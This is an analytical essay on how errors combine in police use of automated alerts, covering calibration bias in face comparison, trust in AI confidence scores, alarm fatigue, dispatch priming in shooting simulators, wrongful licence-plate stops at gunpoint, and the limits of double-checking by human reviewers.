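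Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, reanalysed tests of professional examiners to see whether phrases such as "strong support" were justified. In one test, 57 examiners each judged 20 pairs of faces. The pair with the strongest evidence had a ratio of about 27, but 30 of the 57 examiners had chosen "strong support" for that pair.

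Dividing the published counts gives nearly the same answer. Examiners chose "strong support" in 158 of 684 judgments of true pairs (23.1%) and 4 of 456 judgments of false pairs (0.9%), a ratio of about 26. Four mistakes are too few for a precise estimate, but a true ratio of 1,000 would produce only about 0.1 mistakes on average. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, and easier ones might justify stronger language, but the street-camera images police get are often difficult too.

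Software can produce likelihood ratios by calibrating its scores on many pairs of faces whose identities are known. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested this on eight systems using 4,991 computer-generated people. On simulated CCTV and video, a single calibration for everyone overstated the strength of the evidence for some ancestry groups and understated it for others, and the extremes differed roughly fivefold. If the calibration was right for the average group, a reported ratio of 1,000 should be about 470 for Indonesian faces and 2,600 for Northern European ones.

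The size of this bias is uncertain because it was roughly half as large with a second image generator. The software also overstated the evidence for Indian faces and understated it for white ones in two sets of real photographs. The gap was at least as large in one set and much smaller in the other, which had better pictures. Adjusting the scores against a set of reference faces reduced the differences without removing them.

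A more basic problem for police searches is that 7–9% of artificial look-alike pairs received a ratio above 100, even though each pair showed two different people. The ratios compare a suspect with an ordinary stranger, but a database search picks out the strangers who look most like the culprit.

Other researchers are trying to preserve more information. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* takes account of pose and image quality when comparing a face with video. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) uses the measurements themselves, because reducing them to one similarity score discards information about how typical they are. Both approaches still require judgment. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Automatic face comparison*, experts at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, where Geradts works, interpret the score and decide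 in each case whether the algorithm is suitable.

### Do people decide better when they see the doubt?

An accurate number is useful only if people respond to it sensibly. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013), students and online volunteers read about a theft trial in which an expert gave the strength of the evidence either in words or as a likelihood ratio. Both formats changed people's beliefs by similar amounts, and by much less than Bayes' rule requires. But when the expert described weak evidence of guilt in words, readers tended to become less convinced that the defendant was guilty. Numbers reduced that misunderstanding.

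People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score with enough practice. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 online volunteers moving dots, an AI system's answer about which colour was most common, and the system's stated confidence. The colours were equally common, so the confidence was the only real clue to whether the answer would be marked right. When the system was overconfident, volunteers accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten of fifty rounds and 19% in the last ten.

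However, the volunteers found out immediately after each round whether they had been right. An officer who responded to one alert a week would need about a year to see fifty, and would often never learn what had caused each one. Even with immediate feedback, 44% of the volunteers failed to adapt when high confidence meant that the system was probably wrong.

Other recent experiments give less reason to think that displaying confidence is enough. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt slightly surer of their decisions when the AI was more certain, and explanations didn't affect their confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI system's confidence didn't strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, though the paper cites a medical study in which showing confidence improved diagnoses. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance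 in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people knew the AI had been about 76% accurate, yet answered only about half the questions correctly after seeing its predictions. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

One possible remedy is to adjust the probability shown to the person reading the alert. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when researchers adjusted calibrated probabilities using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge risks and probabilities. It also cites earlier work in which exaggerating an AI system's confidence improved results by encouraging people to follow the system's advice.

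Exaggeration would be dangerous in police alerts, because a reviewer's job is to catch the machine's errors. Even a well-meant adjustment for one reader leaves the number uncalibrated, and it would mislead the next person who took it literally or used it in a calculation. None of these experiments involved police alerts, so a force would have to test any such display on its own staff.

### Graded alarms and too many alarms

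A simpler way to show doubt is to give an alarm several levels. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood alarm displays*, asked laboratory volunteers to do a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for signals. Alarms used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. These graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey reported a laboratory experiment in which people trusted graded alarms more than yes-or-no alarms and performed better with them.

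Suppose a police force receives 100 alerts, of which ten are each 90% likely to be real and ninety are each 5% likely. On average, 13.5 are real. If all 100 look the same, officers have no reason to treat any of them differently. If officers can see the confidence levels, they can go first to the ten high-confidence alerts, which on average contain two thirds of the real cases. But help may come later for the other 4.5, which are in the low-confidence group. The confidence levels also have to be well calibrated, and a dispatcher passing on an alert can leave out "low confidence" as easily as any other caveat.

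Without such levels, people who receive many false alarms may start ignoring alarms in general or responding to them more slowly, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of laboratory participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If a quarter of alarms are real and someone answers a quarter of all alarms without knowing which are real, they will miss three quarters of the real ones.

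Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital for a study published in 2015. Nurses responded more slowly when the previous two hours had included more alarms that needed no action.

False alarms don't always lead people to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings that aircraft were getting too close, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more of them, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted late. The controllers could see the aircraft on their own displays and had often acted before the warning came, whereas a patrol officer on the way to a gunshot alert has no equivalent display.

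Burglar alarms are the clearest police example. Rana Sampson's *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for American police, estimates that 94–98% of alarm calls are false. In 2000, Salt Lake City responded to false alarms by generally refusing to send officers until someone had verified the alarm. This policy frees officers for other emergencies but delays their response to real burglaries.

A police force can suffer from both alarm fatigue and excessive trust in alerts, because some people see far more alerts than others. Someone who reviews gun alerts all day may see hundreds of harmless objects and start to look less carefully. A patrol officer may get only one call a year that began with such an alert. The officer receives it as a report of a person with a gun, and has had no chance to learn how often calls that begin this way are wrong.

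## How does an alert change what armed officers do on arrival?

In *dispatch priming*, information that officers receive on the way to a scene affects what they perceive and do on arrival. This is often useful, because an officer who knows about a gun can keep a safe distance. But a false message has the same effect as a true one until something corrects it.

### A phone or a gun

Paul Taylor, a former police officer who became a criminologist, measured the effect of false messages in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019). The experiment randomly assigned 306 serving officers to hear different versions of the same call. According to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*, the officers came from 18 agencies and averaged 11 years' experience. Each had a laser training pistol and faced a blank screen while a dispatcher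 reported a possible trespass by a man walking around a house and looking in the windows.

About a third of the officers heard nothing more. Another third heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the rest heard that he appeared to be talking on a phone. A man matching the description then appeared on the screen with his hands in his jacket. After a few seconds he whipped out his right hand and pointed either a phone, as if to film the officer, or a gun.

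| Update on the way | Shot him when he drew a phone | Shot him when he drew a gun |
|---|---|---|
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| None | 28% | 100% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

Taylor's explanation is that officers get nearly all of their first understanding of a call from the dispatcher, and that people under time pressure cling to their first interpretation. Officers who had been told of a gunman saw one when the man moved suddenly, because the movement fitted what they had heard. In a university press release, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), Taylor rejects the idea that officers simply put their own safety first. The 6% figure supports this, because officers who fired whenever in doubt would have shot the man with the phone about equally often in all three groups.

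Each percentage comes from only about fifty officers, so although the observed gap between 62% and 28% is 34 percentage points, the true gap could be roughly 16 to 52 points. Even 16 points would be a large effect for one sentence from a dispatcher.

Taylor's experiment is much better evidence that the message matters than of how often officers shoot unarmed people whom a caller or a camera wrongly reports as armed. The 62% comes from an encounter with only one man, so it doesn't mean that officers would shoot most such people. He thrust a phone at them as if it were a pistol, which few people do, and they had almost no time and couldn't take cover. The scene was so hard that more than a quarter of the officers who had heard nothing about a weapon still shot him.

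The study also can't show how much a correct warning protects officers, because everyone fired at the man with the gun. Taylor noticed, but did not formally test, that officers expecting a phone fired much later when the man drew a gun, so a false reassurance could be dangerous too.

### How a message could lead to a shot

A message about a gun might make an officer more ready to shoot before the man moves. Or it might leave the officer neutral until then, but make the man's hand look more like it is holding a gun when it moves. Psychologists try to separate these possibilities with the *drift diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence.

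In this model, a marker moves along a line from 0, where the officer decides not to shoot, to a, where the officer decides to shoot. It starts at a fraction z of the way along, which represents any bias the officer arrives with. What the officer sees then pushes the marker up or down. The pushes are noisy, but their average strength is v, which is positive if the object looks like a gun and negative if it looks harmless. The officer acts when the marker reaches either end. With the noise set to a standard size, the chance of shooting is

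P(shoot) = (1 − e^(−2vza)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Suppose a is 2 and a man with a phone produces a v of −1. An officer with an unbiased starting point (z = 0.5) shoots him 12% of the time. That figure rises to 29% if a message moves the starting point to 0.7, or if it leaves the starting point alone and weakens the evidence, v, to −0.45. Both changes produce the same error rate, but timing can distinguish them, because a biased start makes mistaken shots unusually fast, while weaker evidence slows decisions in general.

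An officer who can wait for twice as much evidence (a = 4) makes fewer mistakes, 9% with the biased start and 14% with the weaker evidence.

In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018) fitted the model to the choices of students and police officers. Participants saw photographs of Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects, and had 0.65 seconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". A message before each photograph gave the man's race. Half of the messages also said that he was armed, which was true 75% of the time, and participants knew this was usually but not always right. These are the results for officers in the last of the three studies.

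| Officers' mistakes | Message gave only race | Message also said "armed" |
|---|---|---|
| Shot an unarmed man | 13.3% | 21.7% |
| Failed to shoot an armed man | 25.0% | 14.5% |

Participants gathered evidence for shooting faster when the message was right, and evidence for holding fire more slowly when it was wrong. Surprisingly, the message also shifted their starting point slightly away from shooting. Johnson and colleagues suspect that participants knew the message might be wrong and overcorrected. Several said they had tried to ignore it, but their mistakes show they failed.

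If the same is true on patrol, telling officers to keep an open mind will not be enough. But pressing a button in response to 160 photographs is very different from driving for several minutes towards a possible gunman, and real fear might well move the starting point the other way.

The table also shows that a weapon message can prevent mistakes. If both kinds of mistake counted equally, and officers reacted the same way however reliable the messages were, the "armed" message would do more good than harm only when it was right more than 44% of the time. But the two kinds aren't equal, because many Americans carry guns legally and an officer who doesn't shoot an armed person has often made the right decision.

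### Race in the simulator

In Johnson and colleagues' last study, officers who received no message were initially slightly more inclined to shoot Black men than white men. This initial bias didn't measurably affect whom they shot, apparently because they waited for more evidence than students did. The bias disappeared when a message gave the man's race in advance.

*Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and more realistic experiment. In it, 659 Milwaukee officers watched videos of eight common situations, such as a traffic stop or a shoplifting call, and responded with a realistic handgun. They were more likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic. In the paper's model, the difference came from how officers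 gathered evidence once they could see the object, not from a bias they started with.

The situation and the suspect's behaviour mattered more than race, and they did change the starting point. Each situation always came with its own dispatch message, so the experiment can't separate the message's effect from that of everything else in the video. In one situation, officers heard that someone had "positively identified" the suspect in a recent armed robbery, a phrase police have also used for facial recognition matches. None of the messages said the suspect was carrying a weapon at the time.

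The race result warrants some caution because Pleskac and colleagues hadn't expected it and only twenty actors played the suspects. A few actors who moved in an unusually alarming way could account for part of it. The result held when the researchers considered only each officer's first encounter with a situation. It also reappeared in 81 of 100 simulated repeats, but those simulations assumed the original estimate was right.

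In a Replication Index blog post written with ChatGPT, *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias*, Ulrich Schimmack criticised the researchers' openness. The team collected the simulator data in 2017, but Johnson and Cesario did not mention the results in papers they published in 2019 that played down racial disparities in police shootings. They later retracted one of those papers. Schimmack's complaint is reasonable, because readers would have wanted to know about conflicting evidence from the same researchers, but it does not weaken the experiment. By his account, officers were about 1.5 times as likely to shoot the unarmed, non-threatening Black suspects by mistake, with a plausible range from about 1.0 (no difference) to 2.0.

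### From the dispatch room to a Chicago street

Some evidence suggests that a dispatcher's judgment also influences officers on real calls. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) cites research by Jessica Gillooly on calls about mental health or public assaults. Officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to record such a call as high priority at the scene if the dispatch centre had already done so. Recording a priority is very different from using force, but the finding suggests that the first description still affects officers' judgment after they have seen the scene themselves.

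Gillooly had also worked as a call-taker. Gillooly (2019) describes a call about a man with a gun in his waistband. It wasn't clear that he was breaking any law, since Michigan allows people to carry concealed firearms, but a trainer said to hurry up and enter the call as "man with gun", and the dispatcher sent seven police cars.

Gunshot detection alerts prime officers in a similar way, by telling them that someone nearby has probably just fired a gun. At about 11:30 p.m. on 25 January 2024, three Chicago officers answering a ShotSpotter alert saw a boy standing near a house. According to Hochhauser, a legal intern at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposes the technology, one of them asked him, "What you doing bro, you good?" After a loud bang, an officer fired towards him.

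The bang was a firework. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024) reports that video shows the boy lighting fireworks as the police approached, and an officer yelling "shots fired". The boy was unhurt, and police found no gun. According to Hochhauser, the police had first said that a man fired at the officers. COPA, the city's police oversight office, established that nobody had, and the police superintendent put the officers on administrative duty for 30 days.

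The alert probably made the bang sound more like a gunshot to the officer, but a sudden explosion a few yards away at night might have startled an officer into firing even without an alert. One case isn't enough to tell whether the alert made the difference. Chicago's officers answered dozens of alerts a day, nearly all without firing a shot, so the risk on any one visit is small even if alerts increase it. If the boy's fireworks also set off the original alert, the officer may have taken a second harmless bang as confirmation of the first.

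### Stops at gunpoint after a licence plate alert

A licence plate alert can be wrong because the camera misread the plate, or because the record on the police *hot list* of wanted vehicles is wrong or out of date. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) analysed 27 cases of wrongful stops since 2018. Camera errors caused about a third of the cases, and human errors the rest. In nearly two thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people. The share is probably lower among all wrongful stops, because stops at gunpoint are more likely to reach the news. The institute also represents residents who are suing cities over the cameras.

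In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four children at gunpoint after an alert about their vehicle. The Institute for Justice attributes the stop to a misread plate, but police said at the time that the number matched a stolen motorcycle from Montana. If so, the camera read the number correctly, but the match didn't take the state into account. Either way, officers could have caught the mistake by comparing the full alert with the vehicle in front of them.

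A stop in Gunnison, Colorado, on 27 September 2026 shows how an officer can keep following an alert after evidence contradicts it. Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026) draws on the police report and body camera video. Shortly after midnight, a camera made by Flock Safety, the leading supplier, sent Officer Chester Morris an alert for a stolen vehicle. The plate in the alert differed by one character from the plate on the car Kimberly Yadon was driving. She was taking her daughter and a friend home from a school bonfire.

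Morris asked the dispatcher to check the plate, and the dispatcher found no record of a theft. He sensibly asked for a second check with the letter O in place of a zero, since cameras confuse those characters, but that also found no record. He had little evidence left except a blurry picture, yet he still stopped the car and drew his handgun. He lowered it when he recognised Yadon's daughter from his work at her school, and told the deputies beside him, "This will probably be the wrong vehicle." The two negative checks should have led him to that conclusion before the stop. The stolen plate turned out to belong to a trailer.

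That February in Sherwood, Arkansas, another misread plate led officers to order a couple out of their car at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby was in the back. Carscoops reports that the police handcuffed both parents before clearing up the mistake.

On 6 August 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped Amber Newell with guns drawn after a camera correctly identified her car as one listed in connection with a Milwaukee homicide. When the officers called the Milwaukee police, they learned that the department no longer wanted the car or anyone in it, as Quirk and Hanson (2026) report in *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*. Milwaukee's staff had failed to remove the alert. It was Newell's second such stop in a week, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*. KRTV's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database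 error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026) reports that she lost two jobs because of the episode.

Brookfield's police chief said the officers' actions were "consistent" with the information they had. That may be true, but one phone call could correct that information. A better camera would not have helped Newell, because the stop resulted from a correct reading of her plate. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* reports a similar case in California in 2018, when officers held Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint while the brothers were on their way to a family Thanksgiving. Police had already recovered the supposedly stolen rental car but had not updated the list.

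404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes an audit that found Los Angeles police had investigated 161 people in two months over cars their system wrongly listed as stolen.

Perception may matter less in these stops than in Taylor's experiment. Gunnison's officer carried out what police call a felony stop, in which officers draw their guns and order people out one at a time. The category in a message, such as "stolen" or "homicide", can determine the procedure before anyone has looked at the driver. But officers have some choice. In Plymouth, Minnesota, four police cars boxed in the motoring journalist Joel Feder over a misread plate. FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* reports that officers kept their hands on their holsters but never drew their guns, and Feder showed them papers proving that the car wasn't stolen.

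### Does it matter that the message came from a machine?

No published experiment seems to have compared officers' responses to a weapon report from a machine with their responses to the same report from a caller. In Taylor's experiment, every update came from a dispatcher and none mentioned a camera or software.

A machine's alert could have a stronger effect than a person's report. It may seem more objective than a frightened neighbour's call, and it often comes with a picture, a plate number or a count of shots. A caller, unlike an alert, can express doubt or answer questions. But alarm fatigue could weaken an alert's effect. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, a "same person" label had the same influence whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, which suggests that the source may not matter much. Sometimes the officer doesn't know the source, as may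 have happened at Kenwood.

Researchers could test this by repeating Taylor's trespass call and telling some officers that a neighbour saw the gun and others that camera software detected it. The difference is likely to be smaller than the one Taylor found, so the study would need more officers. If every officer saw the man draw a phone, reliably detecting a gap between 62% and 50% would take about 265 officers in each group, compared with Taylor's fifty or so.

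### Should dispatchers pass on every report of a weapon?

The case for warning officers about weapons is that they can die if nobody does. Blair, Pollock and colleagues (2011), in *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, found that officers generally couldn't fire before an armed suspect did. An officer who first learns about a gun on seeing it may have no time to react. Frayne and Clawson (2023), in *Use-Of-Force Decision-Making Processes*, tell dispatch instructors that Johnson and colleagues' experiments support the standard practice of telling officers about weapons. The experiments partly support it, since officers were less likely to miss a real gun after a warning, but false warnings led officers to shoot more unarmed men.

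Taylor and the head of the institute that trained him recommend tactics that give officers more time to judge what they are seeing, which police trainers summarise as time, distance and cover. An officer behind a car door can wait to see what someone pulls from a pocket, while one standing in the open ten feet away may not feel able to. Taylor doesn't propose withholding reports, and thinks it unrealistic to expect dispatchers not to mention a weapon or officers to ignore one.

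The finding about reaction times supports this advice too. If an officer in the open usually can't fire first, being quick to shoot is poor protection, and standing behind something solid is much better. But distance makes an object harder to identify, and officers can't always wait when a gunman is already shooting people.

Taylor's second experiment, *“Engineering Resilience” Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions*, tested whether officers without cover could gain a little time by holding their pistols lower. All 313 officers heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun. Remsberg, in *Study: Muzzle position can have major impact on shooting decisions*, reports that nearly two thirds of those who began with their pistols aimed at the man shot him when he drew a phone, compared with 30% of those who held the pistol at navel height. When he drew a gun, every officer fired, taking an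 average of 0.62 seconds with the pistol lowered and 0.51 seconds with it aimed.

The 30% is close to the 28% for officers in the first experiment who had heard nothing about a gun. Lowering the pistol may therefore undo much of the harm of a false message while slowing the officer by about a tenth of a second, although comparing two separate experiments is risky. That delay could still matter against someone who is about to fire. Taylor wants more research before departments make any rule about how officers hold their guns.

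Dispatchers can also help by passing on any doubts about a report. In November 2014, a Cleveland officer responded to a report of a Black male on a swing who was pointing a gun at people. The caller had also said that the gun was "probably fake" and the person "probably a juvenile", but the dispatcher didn't pass this on. Within seconds of arriving, the officer shot Tamir Rice, who was twelve and had an airsoft pistol. Johnson and colleagues propose that dispatchers ask callers how sure they are about a weapon and tell officers the answer. This wouldn't work when callers invent a weapon to get a faster response, and an officer who hears "probably fake" still has to prepare for a real gun. But the officer would have a reason to stop farther away and watch for a few seconds first.

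## How do the errors combine from alert to action?

A dispatcher's misleading message does no harm if a reviewer has already stopped the alert, and a lenient reviewer does less harm if officers arrive expecting a bag rather than a gun. No published study seems to have followed weapon alerts from the camera to what officers did, so an example of how the errors combine has to use some invented numbers.

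### A thousand weapon alerts

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that reach the reviewer | 1,000 | Chosen for convenience |
| Alerts that show a real gun | 10 | Assumed, close to Baltimore County's figure |
| Real alerts the reviewer passes | 95% | Assumed |
| False alerts a careful reviewer passes | 10% | Assumed, within the 8.5–21% measured for faces |
| False alerts a trusting reviewer passes | 30% | Assumed |
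| Chance that a harmless person makes a sudden, ambiguous movement | Unknown | Cancels out below |
| Chance that an officer then shoots, with no weapon information | 28% | Measured in a simulator |
| The same chance after hearing "holding a gun" | 62% | Measured in a simulator |

The figure of ten real guns may be slightly high, since The Banner reports that fewer than 1% of Baltimore County's alerts required a call to the police. The 95% may also be too high, because volunteers who compared faces in a study by Edakoth and colleagues rejected a third of the true matches.

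The careful reviewer sends police to 9.5 real guns and 99 false alarms, so 8.8% of the dispatches are right. If trust in the machine leads the reviewer to pass 30% of false alerts, false dispatches rise to 297 and precision falls to 3.1%. The expected number of mistaken shootings is

false dispatches × chance of a sudden, ambiguous movement × chance that the officer then shoots

Nobody knows the middle number, but it cancels out in a comparison if it stays the same. The trusting reviewer triples the first number. Telling officers that the person is "holding a gun", instead of giving no weapon information, multiplies the last number by 62/28, or about 2.2. Together the two changes multiply the expected number of mistaken shootings by about 6.6.

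The combined factor uses only the ratio between the simulator percentages. The percentages themselves are not street rates, so multiplying 297 by 62% would not predict how many people police shoot, and even the ratio may differ on the street. With about fifty officers per message, the true ratio in the simulator could plausibly be from 1.4 to 3.6, which would make the combined factor about 4 to 11.

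The assumed tripling is more doubtful. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a "same person" label led volunteers to accept about a third more false pairs, not three times as many. That increase would raise the reviewer's 10% to 13% and the combined factor to only 2.9. But officers in London's early facial recognition trials accepted nearly half of the false matches, so 30% is not absurd for a reviewer who trusts the machine.

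### Which improvement helps most?

Because the numbers multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected number of mistaken shootings. The table starts from the worse case, with a trusting reviewer and a message about a gun, and changes one thing at a time. It shows expected mistaken shootings, with the starting case set to 100. All the improvements are assumptions except the change of message, which uses the simulator figures.

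| Change | False dispatches | Real guns the reviewers miss | Mistaken shootings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 297 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Software produces half as many false alerts | 149 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Message doesn't mention a weapon | 297 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Careful reviewer passes 10% of false alerts | 99 | 0.5 | 33 |
| Second, independent reviewer with the same error rates | 89 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Careful and strict reviewer passes 80% of real alerts and 2% of false ones | 20 | 2.0 | 7 |

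Better software and better review also reduce the number of harmless people whom armed officers confront. Changing the message prevents none of the 297 false dispatches, and leaving out the weapon would mean that officers weren't warned about real guns. A message that mentioned the gun but conveyed doubt might avoid the second problem, but Taylor's experiment didn't test one.

The base rate affects the number of false alarms police respond to much less than it affects precision. If 20 of the 1,000 alerts were real instead of 10, precision would nearly double, from 3.1% to 6.1%, but police would still respond to 294 false alarms. A police chief who watched only precision could think the system had improved even though officers were confronting almost as many harmless people as before.

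Strict review avoids the most false dispatches in the table, but it also misses the most real guns. Edakoth and colleagues analysed their results using signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's skill from how much certainty the reviewer demands. Under its standard assumptions, the careful and strict reviewers are about equally skilled. Moving from careful to strict review avoids 79 more false dispatches and misses 1.5 more real guns, or about 53 false dispatches avoided for each extra gun missed.

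Whether that is a good trade depends on what a missed gun leads to. A school might reasonably accept 53 frightening stops to avoid missing one gunman, especially if its officers approach carefully. The same choice would be hard to defend on a street where many people carry guns legally, because most of the extra guns found would belong to people doing nothing wrong.

Review also delays the response to real guns that reviewers correctly identify. If a second reviewer takes two minutes, about as long as the review at Kenwood, police arrive two minutes later. A patrol car could start driving during the second review, but that would help only if a cancellation reliably reached the officers in it.

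### Checks that fail together

The second reviewer in the table reduces false dispatches from 297 to 89 only because the calculation treats the two reviewers' mistakes as unrelated. Aircraft engineers often make the same assumption about backup parts. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) explains that if two independent parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But in 1982 a British Airways 747 temporarily lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because they had flown through the same volcanic ash. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up after its guidance computer shut down over a number too large for it to handle. The backup computer was identical, so it had shut down too.

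Two reviewers looking at the same blurred picture have much the same problem as those two computers. Researchers who combine medical tests allow for this by adding a term for dependence, as in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which concerns tests for a disease in sheep. If each reviewer passes a share f of false alerts, and r is the correlation between their decisions on those alerts, both reviewers pass

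f² + r × f × (1 − f)

When nobody has measured the correlation, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* suggests trying low, moderate and high values. The next table does this for two trusting reviewers, using the same correlation for real and false alerts.

| Correlation | False dispatches | Real guns missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 1.0 | 9.2% |
| 0.2 | 131 | 0.9 | 6.5% |
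| 0.5 | 193 | 0.7 | 4.6% |
| 0.8 | 255 | 0.6 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 297 | 0.5 | 3.1% |

At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer only repeats the first one's decisions. In this example, the chance of a gun after both reviewers confirm the alert is below 10% at every correlation, but an officer who hears that two people confirmed it may think a gun is nearly certain.

The reviewer and the machine can also make the same mistakes, as with the look-alike faces that pass a strict threshold and then fool people too. If the same happens with guns, halving the software's false alerts would not quite halve the false dispatches, because the objects that still set off alerts would look more like guns and reviewers would mistake a larger share of them for real ones.

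An object that fools the machine and the reviewer may fool the responding officer too. This is another reason to treat the factor of 6.6 as rough. The extra 198 false alerts that a trusting reviewer passes are probably less convincing than the 99 that even a careful reviewer would pass. If they are also less likely to fool officers, mistaken shootings would rise by less than calculated.

### When everyone relies on someone else

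Hospitals' experience with double checks shows how hard it is to keep two checks independent. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. Nurses nearly always complied, but only 36 doses received an independent check. For 92.5% of the doses, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

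These required checks had no clear effect. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have looked harder because they had a real doubt, although nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well those work.

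*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. The reduction is worthwhile, but a second nurse who independently caught 70% of the errors would have cut the rate to about 0.9. The evidence is thin overall. A review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only thirteen studies, three of them randomised.

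Nurses had understandable reasons for not doing each check from scratch. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, some said they lacked the time and staff, and one said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Someone who dismisses an alert about the same janitor's broom every afternoon could easily come to think the same way.

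People tend to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants who shared the job of checking an automated system found 25% fewer of its failures than people who worked alone, so two people together did no better than one.

Loafing can be hard to detect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Students who believed they were double-checking a robot's work found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered nearly all of each picture and took their time. A police force that recorded only whether its reviewers had opened an image, and for how long, could miss this inattention.

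### Mistakes nobody hears about

Feedback can help reviewers stay careful. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people working in pairs who expected to receive their individual results afterwards were about as careful as people working alone, and the pairs then did better than individuals. But reviewers of police alerts can't easily get such results. In the example with a single trusting reviewer, police respond to about 307 of the 1,000 alerts, and nobody visits the other 693. On average, those 693 include 0.5 real guns, so finding one missed gun would mean investigating about 1,400 dismissed alerts.

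The feedback reviewers do get can also be one-sided. A reviewer who hears only about embarrassing police visits has a reason to dismiss more alerts, while one who hears only about a missed gun has a reason to forward nearly all of them. Neither learns whether they are balancing false alarms against missed threats correctly.

One of the two error rates, the share of false alerts that a reviewer passes, is easy to estimate even without reports from the scene. Since 99% of the alerts are false, it is almost the same as the share of all alerts the reviewer passes, which is 11% for the careful reviewer and 31% for the trusting one. A supervisor could usually tell them apart after fifty alerts. This works only if real guns are known to be rare and both reviewers see similar alerts.

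The share of real guns that a reviewer passes is much harder to measure, because it would take about 5,000 alerts to collect fifty real guns. Airports have a partial solution. Their X-ray machines insert fake threats into pictures of luggage so that screeners don't go long periods without seeing one (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*). Planted gun images could do the same for alert reviewers and give them immediate feedback, provided that no planted image could reach a dispatcher.

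### Do more stages always add safety?

An extra reviewer who can only stop alerts can't increase false dispatches if everyone else works as carefully as before. Adding a reviewer may still help even if people become somewhat less careful. If two reviewers make mistakes independently, each can pass almost 32% of false alerts and together they will still pass no more than a single reviewer who passes 10%. But if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the pair does worse than the single reviewer once each passes more than 17%.

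Cymek's own experiments give the idea some support. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter. In the second experiment, inspectors who saw marks from an earlier inspection spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for those who went first. Yet in the final part of the test, when the second inspectors saw no marks, pairs together found 67% of the targets and people working alone found 36%. Cymek also cites two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals, so pairs don't always do better.

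These pairs got credit for a target if either person found it, which also raised their average number of false alarms to 4.3, compared with 1.6 for individuals. A police system has to choose between that rule and one that requires every reviewer to agree. Letting any one reviewer call the police catches more real guns but sends officers to more false alarms than requiring agreement would.

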